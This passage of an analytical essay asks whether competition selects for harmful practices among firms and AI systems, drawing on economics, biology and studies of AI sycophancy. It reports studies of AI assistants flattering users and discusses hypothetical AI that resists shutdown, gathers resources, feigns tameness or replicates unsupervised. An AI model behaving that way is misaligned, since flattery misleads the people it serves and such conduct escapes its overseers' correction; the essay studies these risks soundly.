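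This partly answers Yudkowsky. No firm in the worked example has offspring either. Birch grows, and Alder, its more careful rival, copies it. A single round of growth and imitation among existing firms can be enough to change how an industry treats the public.

But Alchian says, in the passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), that firms survive if they make a profit, even if it is not the largest profit possible. A firm can therefore spend money on safety and survive, as long as it still makes a profit. Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, that firms prosper when they act as if they were maximising their returns and lose resources when they do not, so economists may assume that firms maximise. Selection of this kind leaves no room for safety measures that do not pay for themselves. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*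 calls Alchian's version much milder. Which version is closer to the truth probably varies by industry.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, doubted both. If a firm does something profitable by accident, it is unclear why it would continue or how another firm could learn from it. Winter also thought that weak competition would mean weak selection. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes him as trying to work out when selection would favour firms that maximise. Most of Winter's objections concern the second term of the Price equation, which Alchian had largely taken for granted.

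Nelson and Winter (1982) offered an answer in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, which takes the organisational *routine* as its basic unit. A routine is a settled way of doing something, such as checking a claim or hiring a clerk. When a firm performs badly, its managers look for new routines, and the market rewards some of those they find. Routines rest largely on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully write down. This is why routines last when individual employees leave, and why other firms find them difficult to copy perfectly. On this account, firms have a kind of inheritance, though it is much less exact than DNA.

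It is hard to say how accurately firms copy one another. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader supposed that other corporations would copy any successful idea, with no need for reproduction. Another replied that W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but few companies had adopted it. The first reader then weakened the claim from "is likely to be copied" to something closer to "conceivably could be". This exchange is only an anecdote, and quality control is harder to imitate than neglect, because a company has to train people to use statistics on a production line but can cancel an inspection with an email.

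### How strongly markets select

If markets remove inefficient firms quickly, a firm will struggle to keep a costly safety measure that its rivals do without. Economists have measured how quickly markets remove inefficient firms by looking at which businesses grow and which close.

Most data record a firm's revenue but not how many goods it sold, which can hide differences in efficiency. Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves from the same ingredients and labour that another uses to make 100. It sells them at 90 pence each and takes £108, while its rival charges £1.10 and takes £110. Judged by revenue, the less efficient bakery looks slightly better. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that efficient producers tend to charge less, and that earlier studies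 had understated the effects of efficiency and demand on survival by mixing them up. The market selects for profitability, and efficiency is only one way to be profitable. An insurer that people trust can keep paying claims generously, even if each claim costs it more than it costs a rival.

Selection also seems to have weakened. When a business becomes more productive than others in its industry, one would expect it to hire more people and the others to shrink. In *Leaving money on the table* (2018), Decker and colleagues report that in the 1990s, employment in young American high-tech factories with productivity one standard deviation above their industry's average grew by 16 percentage points a year more than the industry average. Decker and colleagues also report that after 2000, young high-tech manufacturers responded to their own productivity about half as strongly as at the 1990s peak.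 Their 2018 draft estimated that by 2013 the weaker response had made the private sector about 5% less productive than it would otherwise have been. In the published version, Decker and colleagues (2020) are more careful and call the evidence for a drag on productivity "suggestive". They are more confident that hiring and firing slowed because firms responded less to differences in productivity, even though those differences had grown and gave firms more reason to expand or contract.

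Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024), in *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*, give figures for American factories that can be used in the Price equation. They estimate that an unexpected 10% rise in profitability went with about 1.1 percentage points of extra employment growth in the 1980s, but only about 0.6 in the 2000s. They also estimate that a factory that was 10% more profitable was about 0.8 percentage points less likely to close in the following year in the 1980s, and about 0.6 in the 2000s.

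Suppose, then, that cutting safety makes a factory 10% more profitable and, generously, that the factory gets both the extra growth and the better chance of survival every year. Its advantage over a safe rival would be about 1.2 percentage points a year. Even if no factory ever gave up the practice, factories that cut safety would take about 370 years to grow from 10% of the industry to 90%. With an advantage of 16 points a year, like that of the very productive young high-tech factories in the 1990s, they would take about 30 years.

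None of these studies measured safety, and firms can fail much faster in a crisis than in an ordinary year. Still, the calculation suggests that differences in growth and survival usually act too slowly to spread a moderately profitable bad practice through an industry. If such a practice spreads within a few years, managers are probably copying one another or giving in to their investors. That is less mechanical than the word "selection" implies, and it gives people more chances to refuse.

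Other countries show a similar decline. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) found that job reallocation, the sum of jobs gained and lost at existing firms, had fallen in all 19 European countries it studied, by 21% on average. In many of these countries, firms had also become less responsive to changes in their productivity. This weaker response explained 40% of the fall in reallocation in German manufacturing. *On the Ubiquity of Declining Business Dynamism* (2024) found that market shares in import data also shift less between exporters than they used to, for the vast majority of countries and products. Some economists think the long decline is partly an artefact of measurement, and point out that new business establishments have recently been appearing at a record rate.

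Researchers dispute the causes. Cooper and colleagues attribute the weaker response mainly to the rising cost of hiring and dismissing workers, and find that market power played a minimal role. Biondi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from German data. They find that firms that became more productive increasingly raised their profit margins and moved to methods that need less labour, while the costs of changing the workforce did not explain the weaker response. *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries* (Albrecht and Decker, 2025) found no compelling evidence across American industries that rising market power goes with declining dynamism.

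AI's effect on selection among firms depends on why successful firms grow slowly. If the reason is that hiring is expensive, a firm that can expand by running more software avoids much of the cost, and selection could become strong again. If they prefer higher margins to more customers, AI may just make them richer. They could then afford to be careful, although nothing would compel them to be. Studies that count jobs will also become less informative as firms automate, because a company could double its sales without hiring anyone. But automation is unlikely to explain the whole decline so far, since Biondi and colleagues found that sales also moved between firms less than before.

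### Copying a firm that runs on software

Branwen argues that corporations fail to evolve because they consist of people. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) accepts this and concludes that firms without people would evolve. He argues that an entrepreneur who is exceptionally good at building hardware companies can run only a few, while an AI with the same talent could run a hundred, each with its own seed money and industry.

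In Patel's account, a company could copy its best engineer, including the judgement and tacit knowledge that took years to acquire. It could also copy its managers, or a whole team that works well together. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would report what they learned to a central version, which would pass it on to later copies. Whatever arrangement worked best could then serve as the template for a new company. In terms of the Price equation, the losses in transmission would fall almost to zero. New firms would also inherit what old firms had learned, whereas children do not genetically inherit what their parents learned.

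He is "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms will work, but he sees limits. General Motors could clone a Tesla engineer without obtaining Tesla's self-driving software or the driving data behind it, so the valuable parts of a firm might be no easier to copy than they are now. Like Branwen, he also treats the market as an outside check on firms. A company that absorbed the entire economy would have no market left to show when its plans had gone wrong, so he doubts that one giant firm is inevitable.

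The main difficulty in applying Patel's argument to danger before AGI is that he assumes AGI. He explicitly imagines systems that can do basically anything a human can. Rainey's company with a portable AI system needs less capable AI, but it is also hypothetical. *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, from the consultancy BCG, judged fully autonomous firms infeasible for now because of problems with reasoning, coordinating many AI agents and dealing with the outside world. BCG advises companies on AI, so it has little reason to play down what AI can do. It also expected rapid progress, and wrote that leading models had gone from just over an hour of autonomous work in May 2025 to more than 30 hours that September. Even GPT-6 Astra, about a year newer, scored below half on OpenAI's workflow test.

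The selection-pressure argument requires only that particular practices spread and last, not that anyone copy a whole firm. AI can already help with that if several conditions hold. One is that the practice is in the software. If Birch's way of refusing claims consists of a model, a page of instructions and a record of which refusals customers accepted, Alder could buy most of it from the supplier in an afternoon. But if Birch's success is really due to a well-liked sales director, copying the claims system will not make Alder grow.

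The copy must also behave the same way at Alder. Even an identical program may not, because Alder has different customers, records and rules about what the system may do without asking. The practice must also survive updates. Suppliers replace their models frequently, and a new model may apply an old instruction more leniently or more harshly. The instruction itself lasts better, because a company can give every new model the same order to minimise payouts, long after the manager who wrote it has retired.

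Selection among firms that use AI also requires the firms to remain different from one another. If all insurers rent the same system with the same settings, they can all end up with thin reserves and harsh refusals without any selection among them. A harmful practice then spreads because a supplier decided to offer it. Any competition is between suppliers or between versions of the model, which raises the separate question of whether AI systems themselves are under natural selection.

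Where these conditions hold, even modest technology could have a large effect. In the worked example, a practice that a quarter of its users lose in each period eventually disappears. If software reduced the loss to one in twenty, the same practice, with the same advantage in growth, would settle at 70% of the industry. None of the studies above measured how often firms lose a practice, with or without AI, so nobody knows whether the real change is close to this. Software would preserve careful practices just as well, and it makes some mistakes much easier to correct. A regulator who finds a dangerous setting can order the supplier to change it for every insurer at once, instead of having to get ten thousand human assessors to unlearn a habit.

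## Whether AI systems themselves are under natural selection

When many insurers rent their claims systems from a few suppliers, the insurers compete with one another, and the AI systems also compete to be rented. Hendrycks argues that this competition among AI systems is already a form of natural selection, in which the systems vary and spread, and companies and armies are their environment. A trait can therefore spread even if it harms the organisations that use the AI. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. This harms the ant but gets the fluke into its next host.

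### Three conditions and the traits they favour

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks gives a stricter version in an appendix, which requires the trait itself to be part of the reason its carriers spread. By that standard, a model's behaviour is not under selection if the model sells only because its maker has the biggest advertising budget.

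Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so developers will keep building different systems. Developers can copy a model, adapt it, reuse its training data or imitate a rival's model, so retention does not require anything like birth. Customers adopt some systems and drop others. Web browsers went through a similar process. People abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and unreliable, Chrome spread, and Microsoft later built a browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

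The main weakness of the theory that firms evolve is that copying is inexact. This is much less of a problem for AI systems, because a supplier can install the same model at a thousand companies. A new model is a less exact copy of the old one, but if a behavior came from the training data or from what the developer rewarded, and neither has changed, the new model will probably have it too.

Some of the traits that help an AI system spread are good, such as accuracy and low cost, but seeming useful also helps. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that people who try to reward an AI for being right instead reward it for saying what they think is right, which could teach it to flatter them. Being hard to remove helps as well. A company will probably keep a system it depends on for daily work longer than one it can easily switch off. An agent with more money and influence can achieve more for its owner,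 who then has a reason to keep it.

He calls such traits "selfish" when they help a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. By this definition, an AI that automates a clerk's job is often behaving selfishly. He expects these traits to spread because firms and armies will adopt whatever AI is most effective against their rivals, and developers who build less selfish systems will lose customers to those who don't.

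His historical evidence is that developers have already given up safety for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They cannot do this with the much more capable, self-taught systems that later replaced such programs. This shows that people will accept less transparency for better results. It is weaker evidence that they will accept deception, which can hurt the buyer directly.

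### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Most breeds are friendly and obedient because breeders do not let aggressive dogs reproduce. In the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed, an animal that protects itself and takes what it needs usually leaves more descendants. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to include AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

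Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large steps, whereas natural selection typically works through small changes within a line of descent.

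Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army can develop AI to kill, but the army wants a weapon that obeys it. Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, adds that even hostile states would gain nothing from AI that could turn on its makers. He also says that companies hurry to correct chatbots that encourage suicide or tell a journalist to leave his spouse.

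Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that people who choose AI systems cannot freely choose what they would ideally want, because they have to keep up with competitors. Hendrycks sees little point in calling the selection artificial if an engineer changes an AI to make it more competitive. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy.

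The airline example depends on passengers hearing about crashes and caring about them. Competition protects people much less if customers don't notice the harm, if they enjoy what causes it, or if it falls on someone else. Regulation can help in those cases, and Boudry and Friederich give it part of the credit for safer aircraft and nuclear reactors. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its developers do not fully understand it. But they compare this lack of understanding to that of traditional plant breeders, who knew nothing about DNA and produced some poisonous potato varieties, but still directed the selection.

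They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would return if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Someone could cause this by accident, or deliberately by setting up a tournament in which the most ruthless systems survive. Even then, they suspect that very intelligent systems would plan their own successors, so the process would not be blind. That is not very reassuring, because those plans need not include people.

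Hendrycks could also object that a clever AI might pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need a selfish motive before it had a reason to hide one. They argue that a Darwinian explanation would have to show how AI became slightly more selfish in each generation without developers noticing and selecting against it. They set aside the separate argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because that argument does not depend on evolution.

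What Darwin called unconscious selection falls between deliberate breeding and blind selection: people change a breed by keeping the animals they like best. Boudry and Friederich mention it only briefly, but it fits customers' choices of AI products rather well. Customers decide which assistant to use, but most are not trying to influence what future assistants will be like.

### A flattering assistant and a candid one

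Suppose a man has quarrelled with his brother and asks two AI assistants about it. One tells him candidly that he was partly to blame, while the other flatters him by saying he was right. Researchers call such undeserved agreement or praise *sycophancy*.

In a similar contest, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 Americans to discuss a personal problem briefly with three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Many of them said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Almost half the participants chose one of the other two assistants, so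 a candid product could still find customers.

The same researchers had 1,364 people either talk to one of these assistants for three weeks or use none. Those with the flattering assistant ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and users would find it hard to trace to the assistant, so they would have no reason to switch.

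Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models on 2,000 forum posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users had decided that they had. The models still sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use that AI again. They described the flattering and critical AIs as fair or objective about equally often.

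These experiments may exaggerate the advantage of flattery over candour. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which is much harsher than candour. They argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, but they did not study developers' decisions. They mention in a footnote that one update to OpenAI's GPT-4o caused a public backlash for being "overly sycophantic", so customers sometimes object, at least when the flattery is obvious.

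In a fairer comparison, Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy first while staying respectful, told a second to flatter a little and a third to flatter a lot, and left the fourth at its default settings. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the version told to flatter a lot 8.7%. Yet people rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

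Participants did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the default. With about 50 people using each version, the experiments could have missed a small difference. Still, if the highest-rated version were kept, selection would probably move a candid assistant towards the default and then have little further effect. That pressure is weaker than one that rewards every increase in flattery, although the default already gave way to users often.

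### From a weak preference to a product

Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, which makes AI assistants, looked for a bias towards agreement with the user in three collections of such choices. In two, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, the gap was only 1.5 points. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the extra agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

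A company that relies on votes like these to choose which version of an assistant to release can end up selling a flatterer, even though hardly any voter feels strongly about flattery. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52.5% in the third. Suppose a company has two versions that differ only in how agreeable they are, and releases whichever wins more of 1,000 independent votes. The more agreeable version would win practically every time at 59%, and about 94% of the time at 52.5%. Real versions differ in many other ways, which could easily matter more.

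The company can also change how answers are judged. When users made false or unjustified claims about morals or relationships, the bias towards agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study their differing values, the bias was 2.3 points in the other direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the result depends on who judges the answers and what they are asked to do. This supports Boudry and Friederich, because a company acting as a breeder can choose different judges if it doesn't like the result.

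Firms that buy AI have mixed incentives. If Birch, the invented insurer, wants an assistant to check its calculations, it has good reason to choose the one that does not give in when a manager insists on a wrong figure. For routine writing, it may see no difference. In an experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. If Birch wants an assistant to keep its customers happy, it may prefer the flatterer, even if some customers come away thinking they have more cover than they do. None of these studies observed firms making such choices, so the overall effect of those choices is unknown.

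Hendrycks's prediction about flattery has therefore held up fairly well. But an assistant can flatter people without wanting anything, and in that respect it is more like a spaniel with appealing ears than a wolf. Boudry and Friederich use spaniels to argue that calling a pleasing trait a gene's selfish strategy adds little when breeders are doing the choosing. Unlike spaniels, though, assistants give advice that people act on. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to a flattering assistant were about 10% less willing to repair a conflict than those who had talked to a critical one.

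### What requires AI that spreads by itself

Traits such as flattery, seeming useful without being so, and being hard to replace can spread among current AI products. This requires only that customers keep choosing systems with these traits and that developers keep reproducing them. People can still intervene by retraining a model, changing how they test it or passing a law, but each becomes harder once many firms depend on the system.

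Flattery can also arise without selection. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 existing models a short profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. The models were the same with and without the profile, so the increase did not come from anyone choosing a more flattering model.

Hendrycks's more alarming predictions depend on AI being much more independent. A system that resists shutdown, gathers resources for itself and produces new versions faster than people can check them would have to act against its owners' wishes, or at least without their supervision. His argument that AI would have no reason to cooperate with people also depends on AI becoming far more capable than they are. Until then, people can offer it things such as electricity, money and repairs in return.

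Some cases fall between natural selection and selection by people, because developers already use AI to judge other AI during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery. They then trained a small model with judges that emphasised these values and with judges that played them down. The emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so AI judges do not always favour flattery. An AI turned each value into criteria for grading answers, but people still designed the experiment and measured the result, so they kept some of the control that Boudry and Friederich have in mind. If developers stopped checking what such judges reward, they would still decide when to release a model, but they would know much less about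 which traits they were selecting.

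## When competition rewards short-term gain over long-term survival

Sooner or later, a flood will bring more claims than an insurer with thin reserves can pay. If Alder, the careful insurer in the invented example, has resisted copying Birch, the flood ruins Birch and Alder stays in business. Competition then eliminates the careless firm, though late. This doesn't happen when a disaster ruins careful and careless firms together, because no careful firm is left to take over the customers.

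Selection works by changing competitors' relative positions, so it does not act against a harm that falls equally on all of them. In the Price equation, such a harm cuts every firm's growth factor by the same proportion and leaves the selection term unchanged. Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, makes a similar point about animals that live in groups. An individual succeeds partly by outcompeting its neighbours and partly through its share of what the group produces. Selfishness helps it outcompete its neighbours but reduces what the group produces, and the selfish individual bears only part of that loss.

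### Ten firms and a shared collapse

Suppose that ten identical firms each make £10 million a year. A new practice lets any firm that adopts it take £1 million of yearly profit from the other nine, in equal parts. A lone adopter makes £11 million and its rivals about £9.9 million each. Once all ten have adopted the practice, the gains and losses cancel out and every firm makes £10 million again. But each adopter adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a collapse that would destroy the industry. When all ten adopt, that chance is 2% a year, which leaves the industry a 36% chance of surviving fifty years (0.98^50).

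A firm that has adopted the practice does better every year until the collapse than one that has not, so selection alone would spread it. But managers, unlike genes, can look ahead, and a far-sighted firm might refuse.

That depends on how much the firm cares about later profits. Suppose it discounts them at 5% a year, so £105 next year counts for as much as £100 now. The firm's value is then roughly its yearly profit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly chance of collapse.

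| | The firm refuses | The firm adopts |
|---|---|---|
| No rival has adopted | £200 million | £212 million |
| All nine rivals have adopted | £132 million | £143 million |

The firm does better by adopting in both cases. But if all ten firms adopt, each ends up worth £143 million instead of £200 million, although none has miscalculated and a 5% discount rate is hardly reckless. Even if all its rivals refused, the firm would need a discount rate below 2% to do better by refusing. As more rivals adopt, a rate just below 2% is no longer low enough.

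The number of firms matters as well. Suppose there are only two, the practice still moves £1 million from one to the other, and each adopter adds one percentage point of danger, so that the total danger is the same. If its rival refuses, a firm is worth £200 million if it also refuses and £183 million if it adopts. If its rival adopts, it is worth £150 million if it refuses and £143 million if it adopts. Each firm now bears half of the damage it does instead of a tenth, and at a 5% discount rate this is enough to make refusing the better choice in both cases. But a firm that refuses while its rival adopts makes £9 million a year against the rival's £11 million, and investors who judge by this year's profits will move their money to the rival, even though it is endangering both firms.

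### When adaptation destroys a population

Biologists have built models in which selection ruins a whole population in this way. They call this *evolutionary suicide*, where a viable population adapts until it can no longer persist. The review *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) offers it as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinctions, that the environment changed and the species failed to adapt in time.

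Self-extinction happens only under certain conditions. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, note that earlier models produced it with frequency-dependent selection, in which the value of a trait depends on which traits the others have. Under this kind of selection, what is good for an individual can differ from what is good for the population. The value of the practice in the example also depends on what others do, since it brings a firm £11 million when the other firms refuse it and only £10 million when they adopt it.

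The collapse also has to be sudden. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) explain that evolutionary suicide may happen when a changing trait passes a point at which the population's stable size suddenly disappears. For example, a fish stock might hold steady while the boats get slightly better each year, until one more improvement takes the catch above what the remaining fish can replace. If the stock had shrunk gradually instead, the poorer catch might have driven some boats out of business and reduced the pressure on the fish, so a danger that builds unnoticed and arrives suddenly is worse than one whose harm grows slowly.

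Actual cases of competition destroying a shared resource are harder to find than models of it. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) call this a "collapsing" tragedy, and use "component" tragedy for cases where selfish competition only leaves everyone worse off. Trees in a forest are an example of a component tragedy. They grow tall to shade one another, and the wood this takes makes the forest less productive than if they had all stayed short, but the forest survives.

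Their examples of collapse are small in scale. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* builds fruiting structures that release spores. Cheats that contribute nothing to the structure produce more spores than the others, so they can take over and drive the population extinct. Cape honey bee workers sometimes lay their own eggs instead of helping the colony, which collapses when too few are left to work.

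Most of the tragedies that Rankin and colleagues list stop short of this, for reasons that partly apply to firms. Extra gains often get smaller, as when an animal with a huge territory cannot use all of it. Conflict may also ease as numbers fall and fewer competitors remain. Policing can help too, as in many insect colonies, where workers eat the eggs that other workers lay. Policing is easiest to explain when those who do it lose nothing by it. If punishing cheats requires a sacrifice, everyone would prefer someone else to do it, which recreates the original problem.

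Extinction can act as a safeguard. Populations without defences against cheats die out, so most of those alive today have such defences. Industries and countries can learn similarly, because the collapse of one country's banks frightens regulators elsewhere. But this requires several separate populations, some of which survive, so it gives no protection against a disaster that strikes the whole world economy. Extinction also makes the historical record harder to interpret. As Rankin and colleagues point out, a collapse tends to destroy what a biologist would have studied, so the shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

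### Fish farms and Darwinian demons

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) applied the same reasoning to human society. He uses Moloch, an ancient god who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for arrangements that everyone hates and nobody can leave. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each also produces waste that costs every farm $1 a month, which wipes out all their earnings. A filter costs $300 a month, so when every farm runs one, each makes $700. If one owner then switches his off, he makes $999 while the rest make $699, and the others copy him.

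Steve saves $300 by polluting the lake and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the other farms do. The other 999 farms lose $999 between them. A voluntary pact fails for the same reason, because each farm does best by staying out while all the others join. Imitation alone is enough to pollute the lake, so objections to the idea that firms evolve do not apply to this version of the argument.

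The essay *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic and seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when 95% would be enough to change the outcome. If that means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents, Steve would still turn off his filter. He would count his neighbours' loss as about $50, far less than the $299 he gains, and would keep the filter on only if he valued their money at about 30 cents on the dollar. But a little unselfishness can do more if it leads people to support enforcement. A fine of $300 a month for running without a filter makes cheating unprofitable, and farmers who vote for it go from earning nothing to earning $700 each.

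Alexander hesitates about this remedy for political reasons. In a passage that appears in *Notes From Moloch*, he describes a trade-off between failing to coordinate and tyranny, since an authority strong enough to close every trap might turn out like Stalin. The fish farmers need a much weaker authority, an inspector who can see whether the filters are running.

In *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn explains these traps in evolutionary terms and connects them to AI. He uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that drive short-sighted behaviour and cause widespread harm over time. His online summary, *Darwinian traps and existential risks*, gives the example of cod fishing on the Grand Banks off Newfoundland, where each fleet gained by exceeding its quota and the stock collapsed. He sees the same logic in the competition for weapons, from the stone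 axe to the nuclear bomb. He argues that the limits of human intelligence have so far restricted how lethal weapons can be, and that AI could remove this restriction by helping to design doomsday weapons that states would want as the ultimate deterrent. He thinks this could happen even before an AI takeover or an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Rönn conflates two explanations: that evolution gave people a taste for quick rewards, and that competitors get stuck even when they can see what is coming. The second is enough to explain the worked example. The two also call for different remedies, since education might correct a taste for quick rewards but would not help Steve, who already understands his situation perfectly.

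Rönn also claims that without enforcement the cheats multiply until nobody cooperates. Readers of his summary disputed this. One pointed out that natural selection also produced the body's defences against cancer, and viruses that usually spare their hosts. Another cited a paper arguing that intelligent agents who cooperate with one another can outcompete cheats. Rönn answered that observers like us could exist only in a part of the universe where cooperation happened to succeed, so we overestimate how common it is. That may be true, but it makes his theory compatible with any amount of cooperation we observe. A safer claim is that cheats win when nobody can detect, avoid or punish them. Rönn allows for this on The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, where he said that firms profit from ignoring slave labour among their suppliers unless regulation changes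 that.

### Whether firms are short-sighted

People often blame corporate recklessness on managers who think only of the next quarter. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) traces this complaint back to at least 1985, when a *Journal of Finance* article accused American managers of seeking short-term gains at their shareholders' long-term expense.

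The best-known evidence comes from managers themselves. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed 20 more. Most said they would avoid starting a project that was worth more than it cost if it meant missing the quarter's consensus earnings forecast. In the working paper, the share was 55%, for a project that was "very positive". The working paper's abstract also says that 78% "would" give up economic value in exchange for smooth earnings, while the published abstract says that these executives admit to doing so. Neither abstract says how much value they sacrificed.

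The researchers were surprised that executives preferred real changes in the business to adjustments in the accounts, as one of them said in a press release from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. Part of the reason may be that the scandals at Enron and WorldCom had just made creative accounting dangerous, while postponing maintenance carried no risk of prison.

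Asker and colleagues studied firms' investment rather than executives' statements, comparing listed American companies with similar private ones. They assumed that private companies' few owners put less pressure on managers for quick results. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to changes in investment opportunities. The weak point is that the two groups may have differed in other ways. A company may go public just when its fastest growth is over, and would then invest less for reasons unrelated to impatience. But the difference was largest in industries where share prices respond most to earnings news. We would expect that pattern from short-termism, but not obviously from differences in age or stage of growth.

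There are good reasons to doubt that the problem is as large as the survey suggests. If American managers had been damaging their own companies since 1985, profits should have fallen by now, but they took a larger share of the American economy in the 2010s than in the 1980s. Patient private investors could also have made fortunes by buying neglected companies and financing the projects that their managers had turned down. Stock market investors are sometimes patient too, and they valued Amazon highly through years in which it made little or no profit.

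The selection-pressure argument, however, depends less than one might expect on this dispute, which is about whether managers sacrifice their own shareholders' future. In the worked example, a firm that values its shareholders' future at an ordinary discount rate still adopts the dangerous practice, because nine-tenths of the damage falls on other firms. Longer bonus schemes or an end to quarterly reporting would therefore not be enough to prevent it. Short-termism does make the problem worse, particularly when the few firms in a concentrated industry might otherwise have held back.

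### What protected the ozone layer and airline passengers

Competitors have sometimes escaped the pressure to put short-term gain ahead of long-term survival. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The damage is the same wherever the gas comes from, so a manufacturer that stopped alone would have lost its sales and protected almost nobody. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and the industry resisted regulation for about a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut CFC production. They later tightened it into a near-total phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

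Several things made this easier than saving Alexander's lake. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so the case was closer to the two-firm calculation than to the ten-firm one. The largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell substitutes, and it began to support international limits in 1986. A rule that bound all producers also removed DuPont's fear of losing business to foreign rivals. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out was no longer the best option, and richer members later agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change.

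Cheating can also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling, and others then traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. None of this required a world government, which partly answers Alexander's fear that coordination leads to tyranny.

Airline safety is a less exact parallel. Competition can reward caution there, as Boudry and Friederich argue, because a crash is immediate, public and easy to trace to the airline. That airline bears most of the damage, but a crash also frightens passengers away from other airlines, so they all have a reason to share safety information. Independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from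 penalties. When one airline discovers a fault, the others can therefore fix it too.

Competition has weakened safety even in aviation. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus aircraft, and it wanted to spare its customers the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The plane's software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Regulators grounded the plane worldwide only after two crashes within five months, in 2018 and 2019, had killed 346 people.

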